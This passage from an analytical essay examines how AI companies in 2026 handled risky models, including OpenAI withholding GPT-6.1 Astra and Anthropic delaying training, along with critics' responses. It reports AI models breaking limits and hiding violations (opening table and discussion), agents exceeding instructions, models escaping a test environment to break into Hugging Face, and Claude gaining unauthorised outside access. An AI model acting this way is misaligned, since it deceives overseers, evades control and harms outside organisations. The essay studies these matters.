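| Broken limits | 2 | 8 |
| Share of broken limits it hides | 10% | 30% |
| Hidden violations | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Persistence and the rate of breaking limits both double, and the rate of hiding violations triples, so there are twelve times as many hidden violations. If only persistence had doubled, hidden violations would have doubled too, and the extra completed work might have outweighed them. A developer that scored each trait separately could easily overlook how dangerous the combination is.

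OpenAI could have released the model anyway, released it only to selected customers, or kept everyone on GPT-6 Astra while it worked on a successor. It had placed restrictions on GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and the company released it with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

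That approach works when the danger comes from some users. It helps much less when a model misleads its users, because trustworthy customers with legitimate tasks are also at risk. A limited trial could still have shown how often this happened, but OpenAI already had evidence of the problem from its own tests.

OpenAI and its customers also lost relatively little when it withheld the model. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Customers missed only the improvement from one version to the next. OpenAI also expected to use the withheld model as a base for further training, so it had not wasted all the work. By November, Artificial Analysis was ranking a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

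A later release doesn't prove that OpenAI had solved the problem. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault may not remove the cause of the fault. He also wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that testing agents one at a time can't always predict how they will behave together. He supported the decision to halt the rollout but noted that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

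OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, so another incident could have been unusually damaging.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws to slow the development of AI and described steps that Anthropic had already taken by itself. Three of them involve delay:

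- Anthropic moved the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters for detecting misuse.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to make future models more capable.

The training delay was not a response to an incident, and Anthropic may extend it if safety work goes slowly, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and has set up restricted computing systems to make its most sensitive model weights harder to steal, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Smaller research projects will continue during the delay, and safety research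 is exempt from the 14-day wait.

Amodei wrote that the filters were not yet good enough for more capable models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring. The release pause and the internal limits complement each other, because pausing public release does not address what a model might do inside the company.

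Anthropic can reverse all three. Their main drawback is lost time, and how much that matters depends on rivals. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, for example, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Some critics think the measures are far too weak. Lifland, whose group estimated that the training delay would gain only a few days, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China. He likes the proposed waiting period but would make it longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require.

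The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei argues that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt better practices, though he accepts that staying ahead also speeds up the field. To thezvi, the faster pace isn't worth it if the practices aren't good enough. OpenAI followed Anthropic in inviting outside evaluators to work inside the company, which supports Amodei's argument, but thezvi reports that neither company gives them all the access it promised. It is easier to persuade a rival to let in evaluators than to accept a costly delay. OpenAI had paused some training in September, but it did so after problems with its own agents.

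Others doubt that outsiders can rely on a voluntary pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said of an earlier slowdown at Anthropic that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" (Fortune, 2026). Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides when its safety work is finished and which research counts as safety research. The classification matters because a tool that checks AI-written code for dangerous behaviour may also help researchers build better models faster.

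Some outside evidence suggests that the training delay is real. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, and Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk. Because of this disclosure, careful investors already knew about the delay by 30 November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but the rise is weak evidence about the cost of the delay, because funds that follow a major share index had to buy the stock then.

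Other critics consider such measures needless or harmful. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that the proposed legal speed limit would make the regulator a single point of failure and let the largest companies write rules that keep others out. Others had already rejected the case for slowing down at all before the November announcement. CBS News reported in September that the investor David Sacks wanted AI companies to manage safety risks themselves and thought the warnings were "becoming a panic". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed "doomsday narratives", and President Trump called the worry about danger to humanity a hoax.

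The June suspension gives some support to Le Pogam's point about regulators, because the government shut down a widely used product over flaws that smaller models could find. Amodei proposes letting the government block models, but only through a well-defined administrative process. That would reduce arbitrary decisions. It would not eliminate honest mistakes, though the government could correct a mistake about hosted access within a few weeks.

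AI companies disclosed incidents in 2026 that weaken the argument that they can manage the risks themselves. Two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, and Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. These incidents make it hard to argue that Anthropic had no use for a six-week delay, though they don't prove that such a delay is the right response.

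### Judging the decisions afterwards

Most of these decisions seem to have depended mainly on whether restricting access would remove enough of the danger. It could do so for Mythos Preview, because the danger came mainly from attackers, and the partners could use the model to repair their software, but not for GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults affected ordinary users. This interpretation relies on the companies' stated reasons, and a company has little incentive to say that a shortage of computing power or concern about its share price also influenced its decision.

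Judging whether a decision was right is much harder, because the better a precaution works, the less we can learn from its success about whether it was necessary. Suppose there was a 20% chance that GPT-2 was dangerous, meaning that immediate full release would certainly have led to serious misuse. Suppose also that releasing it in stages had a 50% chance of preventing that misuse. If no misuse appears, the chance that the model was dangerous falls from 20% to 11%. If staging was certain to prevent misuse, the chance stays at 20%, because no misuse would have appeared whether or not the model was dangerous.

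The decisions also affected one another. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers might have used it before Mozilla fixed those 271 flaws. Z.AI might also have learned from it and finished GLM-5.3 sooner, and the government might have intervened two months earlier. Comparing the outcomes of the two releases can't show which policy was better, because defenders had been using Anthropic's model for five months by the time Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights.

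The public record is also selective. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.1 Astra had not met its standard, but a company that released a model after a similar result would have little reason to disclose the result.
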